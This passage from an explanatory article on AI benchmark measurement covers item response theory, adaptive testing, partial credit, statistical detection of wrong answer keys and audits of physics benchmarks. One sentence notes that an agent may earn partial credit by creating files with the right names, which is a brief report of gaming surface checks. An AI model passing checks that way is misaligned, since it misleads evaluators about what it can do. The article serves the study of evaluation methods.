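F(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. With a = 1, a model one unit of ability above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a model four units below passes about 2% of the time. Researchers estimate abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of which models passed which items.

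Multiple-choice questions need a third parameter, the chance level c:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c)F(θ)

This is the same know-or-guess assumption as in the correction above, now applied to each item. (A four-parameter version also lets the top of the curve fall short of 100%, which matters for broken questions.)

Fisher information measures how much one response narrows down the ability of the model that gave it:

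I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / (P(1 − P))

The numerator grows with the slope, which is how quickly the chance of success changes with ability. The denominator is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. Information is therefore high when a small difference in ability changes the results enough to be visible despite the noise. In the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P), so I = a²P(1 − P). Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

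If a model passes one item half the time and another item with the same discrimination 2% of the time, P(1 − P) is 0.25 for the first and 0.0196 for the second, about one thirteenth as much. When the discrimination a is 1, a test of 50 items like the first estimates ability with a standard error of 0.28 units, compared with 1.01 for 50 items like the second. The harder test would need 638 items to reach the same standard error as the easier one.

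Guessing makes this much worse. Peh and colleagues prove that a floor of c multiplies an item's information by 1 − c/P. When a model knows the answer to a four-option question 2% of the time, it gets the question right 26.5% of the time, and the multiplier is 1 − 0.25/0.265, or about 0.06. Roughly 92% of its correct answers are lucky guesses, and their random variation swamps the few that come from knowledge. The table gives each item's information as a share of the most that an open-answer item with the same discrimination can provide:

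| Chance that the model knows the answer | Open answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 20% | 64% | 24% |
| 10% | 36% | 8% |
| 2% | 8% | 0.4% |

The shape of the curve thus explains why items separate models best near the models' own level, which *The Benchmark Ceiling* assumes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses this idea to score whole tests. The score is the information a test provides over some range of ability, divided by the most it could provide if its items kept their discriminations but had ideal difficulties. If models at a single ability level passed each item 2% of the time, the test would score about 0.08 at that level.

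The calculation treats each item's difficulty as known. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) finds that, for many items, information computed this way falls almost to zero at the extremes of model ability, and that averaging over the uncertainty in the difficulties largely prevents this. An item that appears uninformative may therefore just have a poorly measured difficulty.

When every model fails an item, nobody can measure its difficulty. The best-fitting difficulty is infinite, because raising the difficulty always brings the curve closer to a row of zeros. For the same reason, the best-fitting ability of a model that fails everything is minus infinity unless the analyst adds prior assumptions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted two-parameter curves to eight safety benchmarks with results from up to 192 models. Before fitting, they discarded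 as uninformative every item on which all the models had the same result.

### Choosing items to suit the model

If items are most informative near a model's own level, an evaluator can choose items near that level. Adaptive testing, long used in human exams, works this way. As Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Efficiency* describes it, the evaluator chooses the most informative item for the current ability estimate, updates the estimate based on the response, and repeats until the estimate is precise enough.

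In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models during training. They fitted two-parameter curves to the public results of 102 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. They then compared adaptively chosen items with random ones on six other models, each saved at between 61 and 94 points in its training. The method picked very easy items early in training and harder ones as the model improved.

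On MMLU, the adaptive method predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark better than random sampling did, and gave steadier results, with one-fiftieth as many items. Hofmann and colleagues measured steadiness by adding up all the rises and falls along a training curve and dividing by the net change, so lower values are steadier. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the value was 19.8 with 100 random items and 6.1 with 100 adaptive items. Ten adaptive items (10.7) gave about as steady a curve as 500 random ones (10.2). Fitting curves to 500 random items gave 10.9, so the gain came from choosing the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly report that about ten adaptive items were enough to recover the full score on several of their safety benchmarks.

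However, none of this helps with a test that every model fails, because the method needs items of known difficulty near the model's level and such a test has none. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the items no model in their sample solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than the whole sample would soon be given only those items, and evaluators couldn't tell the hard ones from the nearly impossible ones until someone refitted the curves with newer results.

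### Partial progress and sudden gains

A rule like ProgramBench's, which gives no credit if any test fails, can also make later gains look sudden. Suppose each task has 20 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each step right with the same independent probability. At 80% per step it completes about 1% of tasks, at 90% about 12%, and at 95% about 36%, so a 15-point rise in per-step accuracy raises the score by about 35 points. On a 50-task benchmark, the 80% model would more likely than not score zero, and a reader who saw only later models' scores might conclude that the skill had appeared suddenly.

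In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp jumps in performance came mostly from the scoring. If a model gets each token (a word, part of a word or a digit) right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability of roughly p^L. As p rises, p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

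"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, but when the same outputs were rescored by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. The small models had seemed completely unable to do the arithmetic because the test had too few questions to detect their low accuracy. With more test questions, they scored above chance. In the BIG-Bench collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability.

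Later work supports Schaeffer and colleagues only in part. Zhao and colleagues found that some jumps remain under smooth scoring. When they raised MMLU's share of the training mix to 10%, the 80 copies of their small model split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above, and the split remained when they measured the probability the models gave to the right answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites another experiment with smooth measures, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, as evidence that emergence is more than an artefact of scoring. A jump in exact-match accuracy is also a real change for someone who needs a correct sum, even if the digits improved gradually. So a score of zero may come shortly before a steep rise, and partial scores will show early signs of only some of these rises.

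Agent benchmarks increasingly report partial credit for this reason. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, each divided into subtasks with their own checks. The reward for a task is the weighted average of its subtask scores. Ten of the 17 models completed no task in full. Two of the ten, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, had average rewards of 0.25 and 0.10, a difference that strict scoring hides. Across all 782 runs, 63% made some progress but fell short of the 0.95 needed to pass. Smaller gaps are less reliable. GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 each passed one task and averaged 0.27 and 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 46 tasks.

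*Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes a similar weighted score as the main measure whenever success rates are close to zero. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to continuous scores. Its method mostly picks items on which a model's expected score is about one half. A task that no model finishes can be informative on such a scale if models typically earn about half the credit.

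Partial credit has drawbacks too. It again raises the question of what an agent can score without being able to do the task, because an agent may pass several checks just by creating files with the right names. Li and colleagues give such surface checks little weight and put most of the reward on hidden tests. Partial scores can also understate differences that matter to users. On *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), a set of 108 long tasks in ordinary desktop and web software, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3% when each took one action at a time. Their partial scores were much closer, at 49.3% and 41.5%. On the longest tasks, which take a person over 163 minutes, none of the plotted models completed any. Readers need both figures because some tasks, such as filing an expense claim, are useful only when finished.

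### What a zero still establishes

A defender of hard tests can reply that a floor result is informative. If a model solves 0 of 50 tasks, its success rate on tasks of that kind, under those conditions, is probably below 6%. That is useful to someone deciding whether to give the model such work, or to someone worried that the model could do it. The test also leaves room to measure later models. An item that today's best model passes 2% of the time becomes about thirteen times as informative once a successor passes it half the time.

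The upper bound is valid, but only for the prompt, tools and budget of that run, and more attempts or a larger budget may raise it. It also applies only to passing the grader, so if the grader rejects correct work, 50 failures put no limit on what the model can do.

An item becomes more informative as models improve only if it has a finite difficulty, meaning that a sufficiently able system would pass it. Scores of zero can't establish this, because models also score zero on a task with a missing file and will continue to do so however much they improve. Peh and colleagues therefore require both that low-effort strategies fail on an item and that a careful person can reach full marks, so that the difficulty isn't "merely impossibility".

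Both agent benchmarks supply this kind of evidence. Li and colleagues required the official solution to every task to score 1.0 on the full hidden tests, and for each task in *OSWorld 2.0*, two people who had not written it worked through it from start to finish. Such checks show that success is possible and that the grader can detect it. They don't show that scores rise with the intended skill. Showing that requires some test-takers to do better than others, as the stronger students did on MATH. If every model and person tried so far has scored zero, with no partial credit to separate them, the test may turn out to be excellent, but nobody has yet shown that it measures anything.

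## Telling hard questions from broken ones by the pattern of answers

Hard questions and questions with wrong answer keys both have low pass rates, but different models pass them. When some models pass a question and others fail it, a reader can therefore test it without looking at its content. If the question is hard but sound, the models that pass should mostly be the stronger ones. If the answer key is wrong, strong models work out the right answer and lose the point, while weaker ones sometimes match the key by guessing or by making the same mistake as the question's writer.

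### Item-rest correlation

Suppose six models take the timetable test. The table gives each model's score on 97 of the 100 questions and its result on each of the other three, where 1 is a pass.

| Model | Score on 97 questions | Sound, hard item | Item with a wrong key | Item that every model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
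| E | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The item with the wrong key is the 9:40 train question, which is keyed as 12:05 instead of 12:15. Models A and C made the same addition mistake as the question's writer.

The item-rest correlation puts a number on this pattern. It is the ordinary correlation between the models' results on one item and their scores on the rest of the test. (The item itself stays out of the score, since it would otherwise correlate with itself.) For an item marked right or wrong, it equals

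r = (M₁ − M)/s × √(p/(1 − p))

where M₁ is the average score of the models that passed the item, M and s are the average and standard deviation over all the models, and p is the share that passed. The sound item has r = (27.5 − 17.5)/8.54 × 0.71 = 0.83. For the item with the wrong key, r = (10 − 17.5)/8.54 × 0.71 = −0.62. The last item has no correlation at all, because no model passed it and M₁ doesn't exist.

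Six models are too few to show that a question is broken. If two of the six passed at random, the chance that they would be as weak a pair as A and C, or weaker, is 2 in 15, or 13%. Flagging questions by this pattern on a 100-question test would therefore produce many false alarms.

Test designers have rules of thumb for larger groups. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history, uses a similar correlation that includes the item's own score in the total. It counts items as good at 0.30 or above and as poor below 0.10. Of the 831 items with a reported value, 684 were good and 59 were poor. True/false questions had the lowest average, about 0.25 compared with 0.51 overall, as expected when a model can guess right half the time.

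*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies item-rest correlation to 567 MMLU questions, using 66 models from before November 2023. It does the same for 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with up to ten options per question, using 72 models from after June 2024. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84, and its pass rate rose with the models' scores on the other questions. Two others had correlations near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them.

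MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of poorly discriminating items than MMLU. This held at most levels of difficulty, though the two tests were run on different models, which could explain part of the difference. Some MMLU-Pro items still discriminated poorly after expert review. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that MMLU-Pro's builders filtered items by difficulty, not discrimination. As with HLE, this kind of filter also keeps items with wrong answer keys.

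### What a fourth parameter adds

The two- and three-parameter curves described earlier assume that a sufficiently able model will pass every item. The four-parameter model drops this assumption:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, and a, b and c are the item's discrimination, difficulty and chance level, as before. The new parameter d, the upper asymptote or ceiling, is the probability that an arbitrarily able model's answer matches the key. The three-parameter model fixes d at 1.

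A model needs a lot of ability to pass a question with a high b, but no amount of ability is enough if d is low. The table compares two invented four-option questions, both with a = 2 and c = 0.25. One is very hard (b = 2, d = 1), and the other has a wrong answer key (b = 0, d = 0).

| Ability θ | Chance of passing the very hard item | Chance of matching the wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25% | 25% |
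| 0 | 26% | 13% |
| 2 | 63% | under 1% |
| 4 | 99% | 0% |

The weakest models guess both on a hard question with a correct answer key and on a question whose key marks a wrong option as correct, so their results can't distinguish the two. More able models choose the right option more often, so as ability rises, accuracy rises on the hard question and falls on the miskeyed one. On an ambiguous question, accuracy can level off partway, for example at 0.5 if strong models split evenly between two defensible answers and the key accepts only one.

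The fall is clearest on multiple-choice questions, where weak models sometimes match the wrong key by guessing. On an open-answer question with a wrong key, weak models rarely match the key either, so the curve starts near zero and stays there. The exception is a key that contains a common mistake, as with the 9:40 train.

### The forced-ceiling test

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a detector from this difference. They gave 20,986 items from seven benchmarks to 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Three of the benchmarks are exams: multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other four are preference tests, in which the model picks the best of two or more responses to a prompt. Near-copies of one model add little evidence, so Land and Bikel chose models for which the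 correlation between any two right-and-wrong records was below 0.8.

The first step was to drop 137 items on which the models' most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer, which left 19,164 items.

Next, they estimated the models' abilities using only the 16,300 items whose results correlated above 0.2 with the models' accuracy on the rest of the same subset. They set d to 1 for all of these. If they had included the other items, models could have received higher ability estimates by matching wrong answer keys.

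With the abilities fixed, they fitted all four parameters to each item separately. The ceilings (d) clustered at the extremes, with 12,357 items above 0.999 and 151 below 0.001, so d alone was a poor way to rank items by how suspicious they were. Some fits also converged on a bad solution. For example, one item with a wrong answer key got a ceiling of 0.73, although a curve that falls as ability rises described its results better.

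They therefore fitted each item twice more, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0, and compared the two:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which is higher when the curve gives a higher probability to what the models did. A positive Δℓ means a curve falling to zero fits the results better than one rising to 100%. This was true of 874 items.

One of them, from GSM8K, asks how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The right answer, 240, isn't among the options. The answer marked correct is 150, which would be right if Nancy ate one a day. The question's Δℓ was 0.105. If all 114 models had answered independently, the results would be e^(0.105 × 114), or about 160,000, times as likely under the falling curve as under the rising one. But models share training data and methods, so the evidence is weaker than that.

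### How accurate the flags were

Nobody had checked all 20,986 answer keys by hand, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments for and against each key and then label the item. By these labels, 98% of the top 100 flagged items had wrong keys, as did 95% of the top 200. Both figures leave out items with no single best answer. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

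The labels are weak evidence by themselves, since GPT-5.4 could share the other models' mistakes. It was also one of the 114 models, though removing it barely changed the ranking of items. Land and Bikel manually reviewed every item with a Δℓ above 0.05, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes endorsed a key when neither response was clearly better.

The 95% figure also mainly reflects preference tests. By the paper's counts, 596 of the 874 flags fell on one of them, RM-Bench. Some of its items pair a long, flawed response with a very short "correct" one that is often too brief to be useful. The three exams supplied about 30% of the items but only 32 of the flags, so the study gives much less evidence about how precise the test is on exam questions.

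A simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten most able models missed them, did nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Ranking by low discrimination in a two-parameter item response model gave 72.5%. The next table shows the precision of the top 100 flagged items as Land and Bikel removed models while keeping the range of ability about the same.

| Models in the panel | Forced-ceiling test | Misses by the ten ablest |
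|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With seven models, the right-hand column counts misses by all of them. Many benchmark papers test about seven models. With that few, the more elaborate method no longer has an advantage, and more than a quarter of its top flags are false alarms.

### Other ways of reading the same table

Most other detectors start from correlations. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the correlations should be positive. Reporting a single average score makes sense if one ability underlies all the results. The chance of passing each sound item then rises with that ability, and two quantities that both rise with a third can't have a negative covariance. So every item should correlate positively with the total score and shouldn't correlate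 negatively with any other item.

Truong and colleagues applied this method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked each item by its average correlation with the others, and reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious items on each benchmark. On one benchmark, 84% of those 50 had real flaws, and the share was smaller on the other eight.

Response patterns can also expose a faulty grader, which someone reading only the questions and answer keys would miss. One GSM8K question asks for a total in dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such faults can hurt a strong model more than a weak one. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before revision and second from the top afterwards.

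*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compares many of these signals on items that earlier reviews had marked as bad. It also introduces its own signal, which takes each pair of items and measures how much of the variation in one item's results can be explained by a rising curve based on the other. The value is negative if the two items move in opposite directions. An item's final score is the average of these values over all the other items.

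Hardy and colleagues scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one, so a useless signal scores 0.5. On high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, the new signal scored 0.91 and item-rest correlation scored 0.79. The two were almost equal on GSM8K (both 0.87) and on five other MMLU subjects (0.86 and 0.87). For many benchmarks, the simple item-rest correlation therefore works about as well as anything more complicated. None of these signals shows what is wrong with an item, so someone still has to read it.

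Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, used fewer models and more attempts. They ranked six models by their performance on a benchmark, collected 20 responses from each model to every item, and located the point in the ranking where success begins, which they called the item's capability boundary. They flagged an item if its success rate fell from a weaker model to a stronger one by more than chance would explain, with a 5% threshold.

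Hu and colleagues' test flagged 4% to 8% of MATH items, 4% to 28% of GSM8K items and 48% to 58% of GPQA items, depending on which six models they used. It is unlikely that half of GPQA's answer keys are wrong. Land and Bikel's forced-ceiling test, which used 114 models, flagged 6 of 165 GPQA items, or 4%. It flags questions that the top models fail, while Hu and colleagues count any clear reversal in the order of the models. Hu and colleagues' use of 20 attempts measures each model more precisely, but it doesn't show whether a reversal is a feature of the question or a quirk of one of the six models.

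### When every model gives the same wrong answer

The detectors above use only passes and failures, so they can't tell whether an item that every model fails is hard or broken. The answers contain more information. If twelve models miss a four-option question and each picks one of the three wrong options at random, all twelve will agree about once in 177,000 cases, so when they agree, either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake.

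EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test of this signal by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

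The signal missed many errors, however. The comparison included 85 wrong answer keys already known from MMLU-Redux, the hand-checked subset that *Are We Done with MMLU?* introduced. The models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them, so relying on unanimity alone would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

Land and Bikel also inspected the 27 items in their collection on which every generative model had disagreed with the answer key. They judged that the key was wrong for 22 and that the other five had no clear best answer.

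The results were less one-sided in *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions. All twelve models missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same wrong option. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys without seeing the models' answers, and a flag counted only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend each key, agreed with the flag. This process flagged 59 of the 94 questions (63%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed (13%).

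Removing all the flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but left the models' ranking almost unchanged. Questions that every model misses can't affect a ranking, so a stable ranking is not evidence that those questions are sound.

When models unanimously disagree with an answer key, that is weaker evidence of a wrong key on a harder test. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong, and the models unanimously reject 40% of those, as they did for the known errors in MMLU. If they also share a mistake on 0.1% of sound questions, about 95% of the unanimous disagreements will involve wrong keys. On a much harder test, they might share a mistake on 5% of sound questions, which would lower that figure to about 30%. These two rates of shared mistakes are invented, but a new and difficult benchmark is more likely to resemble the second case.

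### Where the pattern misleads

GPQA may contain such shared mistakes. Experts wrote its wrong options to tempt non-experts, and two independent experts had to answer each question correctly. Land and Bikel treat its answer keys as right, partly because checking them takes specialist knowledge. On the six questions their test flagged, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible option that the key marks wrong. One of these questions is which of four genomics problems most often cause errors that are hard to spot. The key lists the third and fourth, but the most common answer among the models that disagreed with it also includes the second. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, so response data alone can't show whether the models or the key are wrong.

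If strong models have memorised a benchmark's answers, they will match even a wrong key, and the item will look sound. Land and Bikel found one possible case among models trained to judge responses. Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with the keys of flagged preference items 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of test.

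The methods also assume that models can be ranked on a single ability. This is close to true for MMLU, where *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* puts the correlation between ability in science and mathematics subjects and ability in the others at 0.965. But the assumption can fail badly for individual models. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a Mistral model whose totals on 5,761 reasoning questions differed by only 17. On one task, the first was about 30 points better when the correct answer was A, and the second about 35 points better when it was C. In a small panel, a few models like these could give a sound item a negative correlation.

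The opposite error is to treat high discrimination as proof of quality. On the timetable test made from faded scans, the models that read smudged digits best would do better on every kind of question, so all the items would correlate with one another.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from bAbI Task 15, a test of basic deduction. In a typical item, the model is told which animals are afraid of which and that Emily is a wolf, and it must name what Emily is afraid of. The correct answer is always a sheep, a mouse, a cat or a wolf. When the researchers grouped 1,000 items by how models performed on them, the groups corresponded to the correct answers. One group contained all 240 items whose answer was "sheep", and another consisted almost entirely of "wolf" items. Models got the same items right partly because they tended to name the same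 animals, whatever the deduction required.

MMLU-Pro has the same problem in a less obvious form. It discriminates better than MMLU, and its additional options, which a language model wrote, lowered scores as intended. But Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchMarker* that some of these options were implausible and others were correct answers too. The conversion to ten options also introduced at least one wrong key. A question about the path of a hawk's falling prey had the right answer, 209.1 metres, in its original source, but MMLU-Pro's key is 198.7. Another benchmark, JudgeBench, then copied the wrong key.

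Balepur and colleagues also found that models scored lower on questions with several writing errors, and that removing these questions changed the models' ranking by more than chance would. They used GPT-5 to find the flaws, and it agreed only moderately with human judges on writing errors. A badly written question can be hard and still separate stronger models from weaker ones, if the stronger models are better at working out what its author meant.

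### Using these checks on a new test

All of these methods are weakest when a very hard test has just come out. When ProgramBench launched, no model had fully passed any task, so every task looked like the last column of the first table. The methods don't work much better when scores are slightly above zero. If seven models average 5% on a benchmark and their results on each item are independent, at least 70% of the items will have no correct answer from any of them. Errors shared between models would raise that share. For all those items, the correlation is undefined and the four-parameter model can't distinguish a high b from a low d.

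Human test-takers can supply the missing passes, as they did for MATH. Partial credit also helps, because Hardy and colleagues' signal works on continuous scores too. Land and Bikel suggest that maintainers repeat their analysis as stronger models arrive, which takes little work if the models' results on each item are public.

Benchmark papers usually publish only averages, but these checks require at least a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. The forced-ceiling test requires nothing else, so even the builders of a secret benchmark could publish the table with numbered items and keep the questions private. Publishing each model's answers as well would let others look for items where all the models give the same answer and the key has a different one.

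*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for more detailed releases that include the content of each item, the exact prompt and settings, the full response and every score. It presents OpenEval, an archive in this form with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. To keep published items from ending up in training data, the paper says, builders can hold some items back, restrict access to verified researchers or delay the release. It also argues that public records make it easier for developers to filter benchmark questions out of their training data. Releasing individual results takes little extra work, because anyone who has computed an average already has them.

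Truong and colleagues also recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since their method became more precise as both numbers increased. Most builders can't afford to run that many models on an expensive agent benchmark, but they can publish their results in a form that others can add to. Until enough results accumulate, a reader with a small table can sort the models by total score and begin by reading, by hand, the items that the top few missed and weaker ones passed.

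## Auditing answer keys and graders in exam-style tests

Patterns in the results can suggest which questions may be flawed, but someone has to work through a question to find out what is wrong with it. An audit does this systematically and can show how much of a low score comes from the models' mistakes rather than flaws in the test.

### How an audit works

The auditor first draws a sample of items, preferably at random and without looking at how models did on them. Without seeing the key or any model's answer, an expert in the subject writes down an answer to each item and decides whether the item is well posed, meaning that its wording determines a single answer. The expert then checks the key and, if the two answers differ, has to work out which is wrong, perhaps with a colleague.

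The expert then reads the model's response and assigns each failure to one of three causes. If the key is wrong or the question is badly posed, the failure is an item error. If the item is sound, the failure is a grader error when the response is correct and a model error when it is wrong. On the timetable test, a failure on the 9:40 question, whose key is 12:05, is an item error, and a correct answer of "12:15 pm" rejected on a sound question is a grader error. The expert has to judge the item first, because a response can't be right or wrong if the question has no definite answer.

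Judging whether an item is well posed is hard because every exam question leaves something unsaid. A timetable question, for example, doesn't usually mention that both stations are in the same time zone. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted a missing assumption as an error only if the answer depends on it and a reader can't infer it from the question.

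### Six physics benchmarks, before and after

Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, ran the largest of these audits in physics. They doubted the low scores on physics benchmarks because physicists who used the models in their work reported that the models were very capable. Three of the six benchmarks they examined, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, draw mostly on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, and CritPt, a set of 70 research-style challenges.

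On four of the benchmarks, reviewers read only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. A question counted as failed on HLE-Physics and PHYBench if the model got it wrong on every attempt (up to five), and on the other two if it got it wrong on one attempt. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers checked every question they took on, whether or not the model had failed it. The team then removed the flawed questions from the first four benchmarks, repaired most of those in the last two, and tested the models again with a single grading method. The table shows what the reviewers found and how GPT-5.6-Sol's average score changed.

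| Benchmark | Item errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

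Of the 308 errors, 63% came from the items, 31% from the graders and 6% from the model. The total combines two kinds of audit and leaves out grader errors on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, where the team had no original verdicts on individual questions.

Some item errors are obvious on inspection. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distance, speed or timing data. The answer key gives 33. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that nobody could determine the answer from the information given, and was marked wrong.

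Other flaws take a specialist to notice. A CritPt challenge concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet in which each particle's spin interacts with three neighbours. It sets the strength of every interaction to 1 and asks for the lowest possible energy to three decimal places. Physicists write such interactions using either Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each interaction multiplies two of them, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, and the question didn't specify which to use. The reviewer fixed this by writing out the full energy formula, which left one right answer without making the physics easier.

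### Where CritPt's missing 50 points went

CritPt's reported score is the hardest of the six to interpret. The 32.3% came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, and covers all 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues could find suitable experts for only 56 of the challenges. They repaired 19 of these and dropped 2, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on the remaining 54.

Most of the rise did not come from the repairs, because the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges with their original wording. Leaving out 14 hard challenges can't explain most of the rise either. Scoring 82.6% on 56 challenges is equivalent to solving about 46 of them, so the model would have scored at least 66% on the full 70 even if it had failed the other 14.

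Ansari and colleagues also ran and graded the test differently. They ran GPT-5.6-Sol with tools switched on inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was not the set-up behind the reported score. They used a different grader and, because CritPt's official answers are secret, graded against answers that their own reviewers had derived. They attribute most of the gap to evaluation differences, by analogy with the faulty graders on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. That is plausible, but their results can't show how much of the gap came from a stricter original grader, wrong official answers or the help of the tools.

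Anthropic's audit of CritPt makes it less likely that the high score is a quirk of one team's reviewers. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic had experts correct 31 problem statements, and that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. The models, attempts and corrections differed, so the agreement between 87.5% and 88.4% is partly a coincidence, but both figures are far above 32.3%.

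### Correct answers that graders reject

In one PHYBench question, three identical balls sit on a smooth table with a rope tied around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. The key is √6P/18. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and PHYBench's grader gave it 0 out of 100. The answer is equal to the key, since multiplying its top and bottom by √6 gives √6P/18.

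That grader scores an answer by its Expression Edit Distance, which is based on how much the formula would have to change to match the key. The method is meant to give partial credit for near misses, and PHYBench reports both the partial-credit score and a stricter accuracy. Ansari and colleagues used the stricter measure, which counts an answer as correct only if it scores 100, because partial credit can hide cases where the grader rejects a correct answer. The 26.5% in the table is therefore lower than PHYBench's usual measure would give.

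Grader errors were common where fixed rules did the grading and rarer where a language model did some or all of it. They caused 88 of 130 failures on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules. They caused only 7 of 120 failures on HLE-Physics, which a language model grades, and UGPhysics, which uses a language model as a backup. In one of those 7, the model gave a polymer's force law with a minus sign to show that the force is attractive, but the answer key gave only the magnitude.

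Models used as judges can make grading errors too. On a cleaned-up set of 4,181 mathematics problems, switching between two judges changed both the scores and the ranking of five leading models. When people checked a sample of the disagreements, one of the two judges was wrong in 96% of the sampled cases. A judge can also be too lenient, and auditing only the answers marked wrong would not reveal this.

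A reader can test a grader without knowing any physics. The simplest check is to take 20 or 30 answer keys, rewrite each in an equivalent form (a fraction as a decimal, or the terms of a sum in another order), submit them as answers and count how many the grader rejects. Submitting slightly wrong versions, with a changed sign or a dropped factor of two, tests for leniency. Both checks require access to the keys.

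### How FrontierMath's error rate went from 5% to 42%

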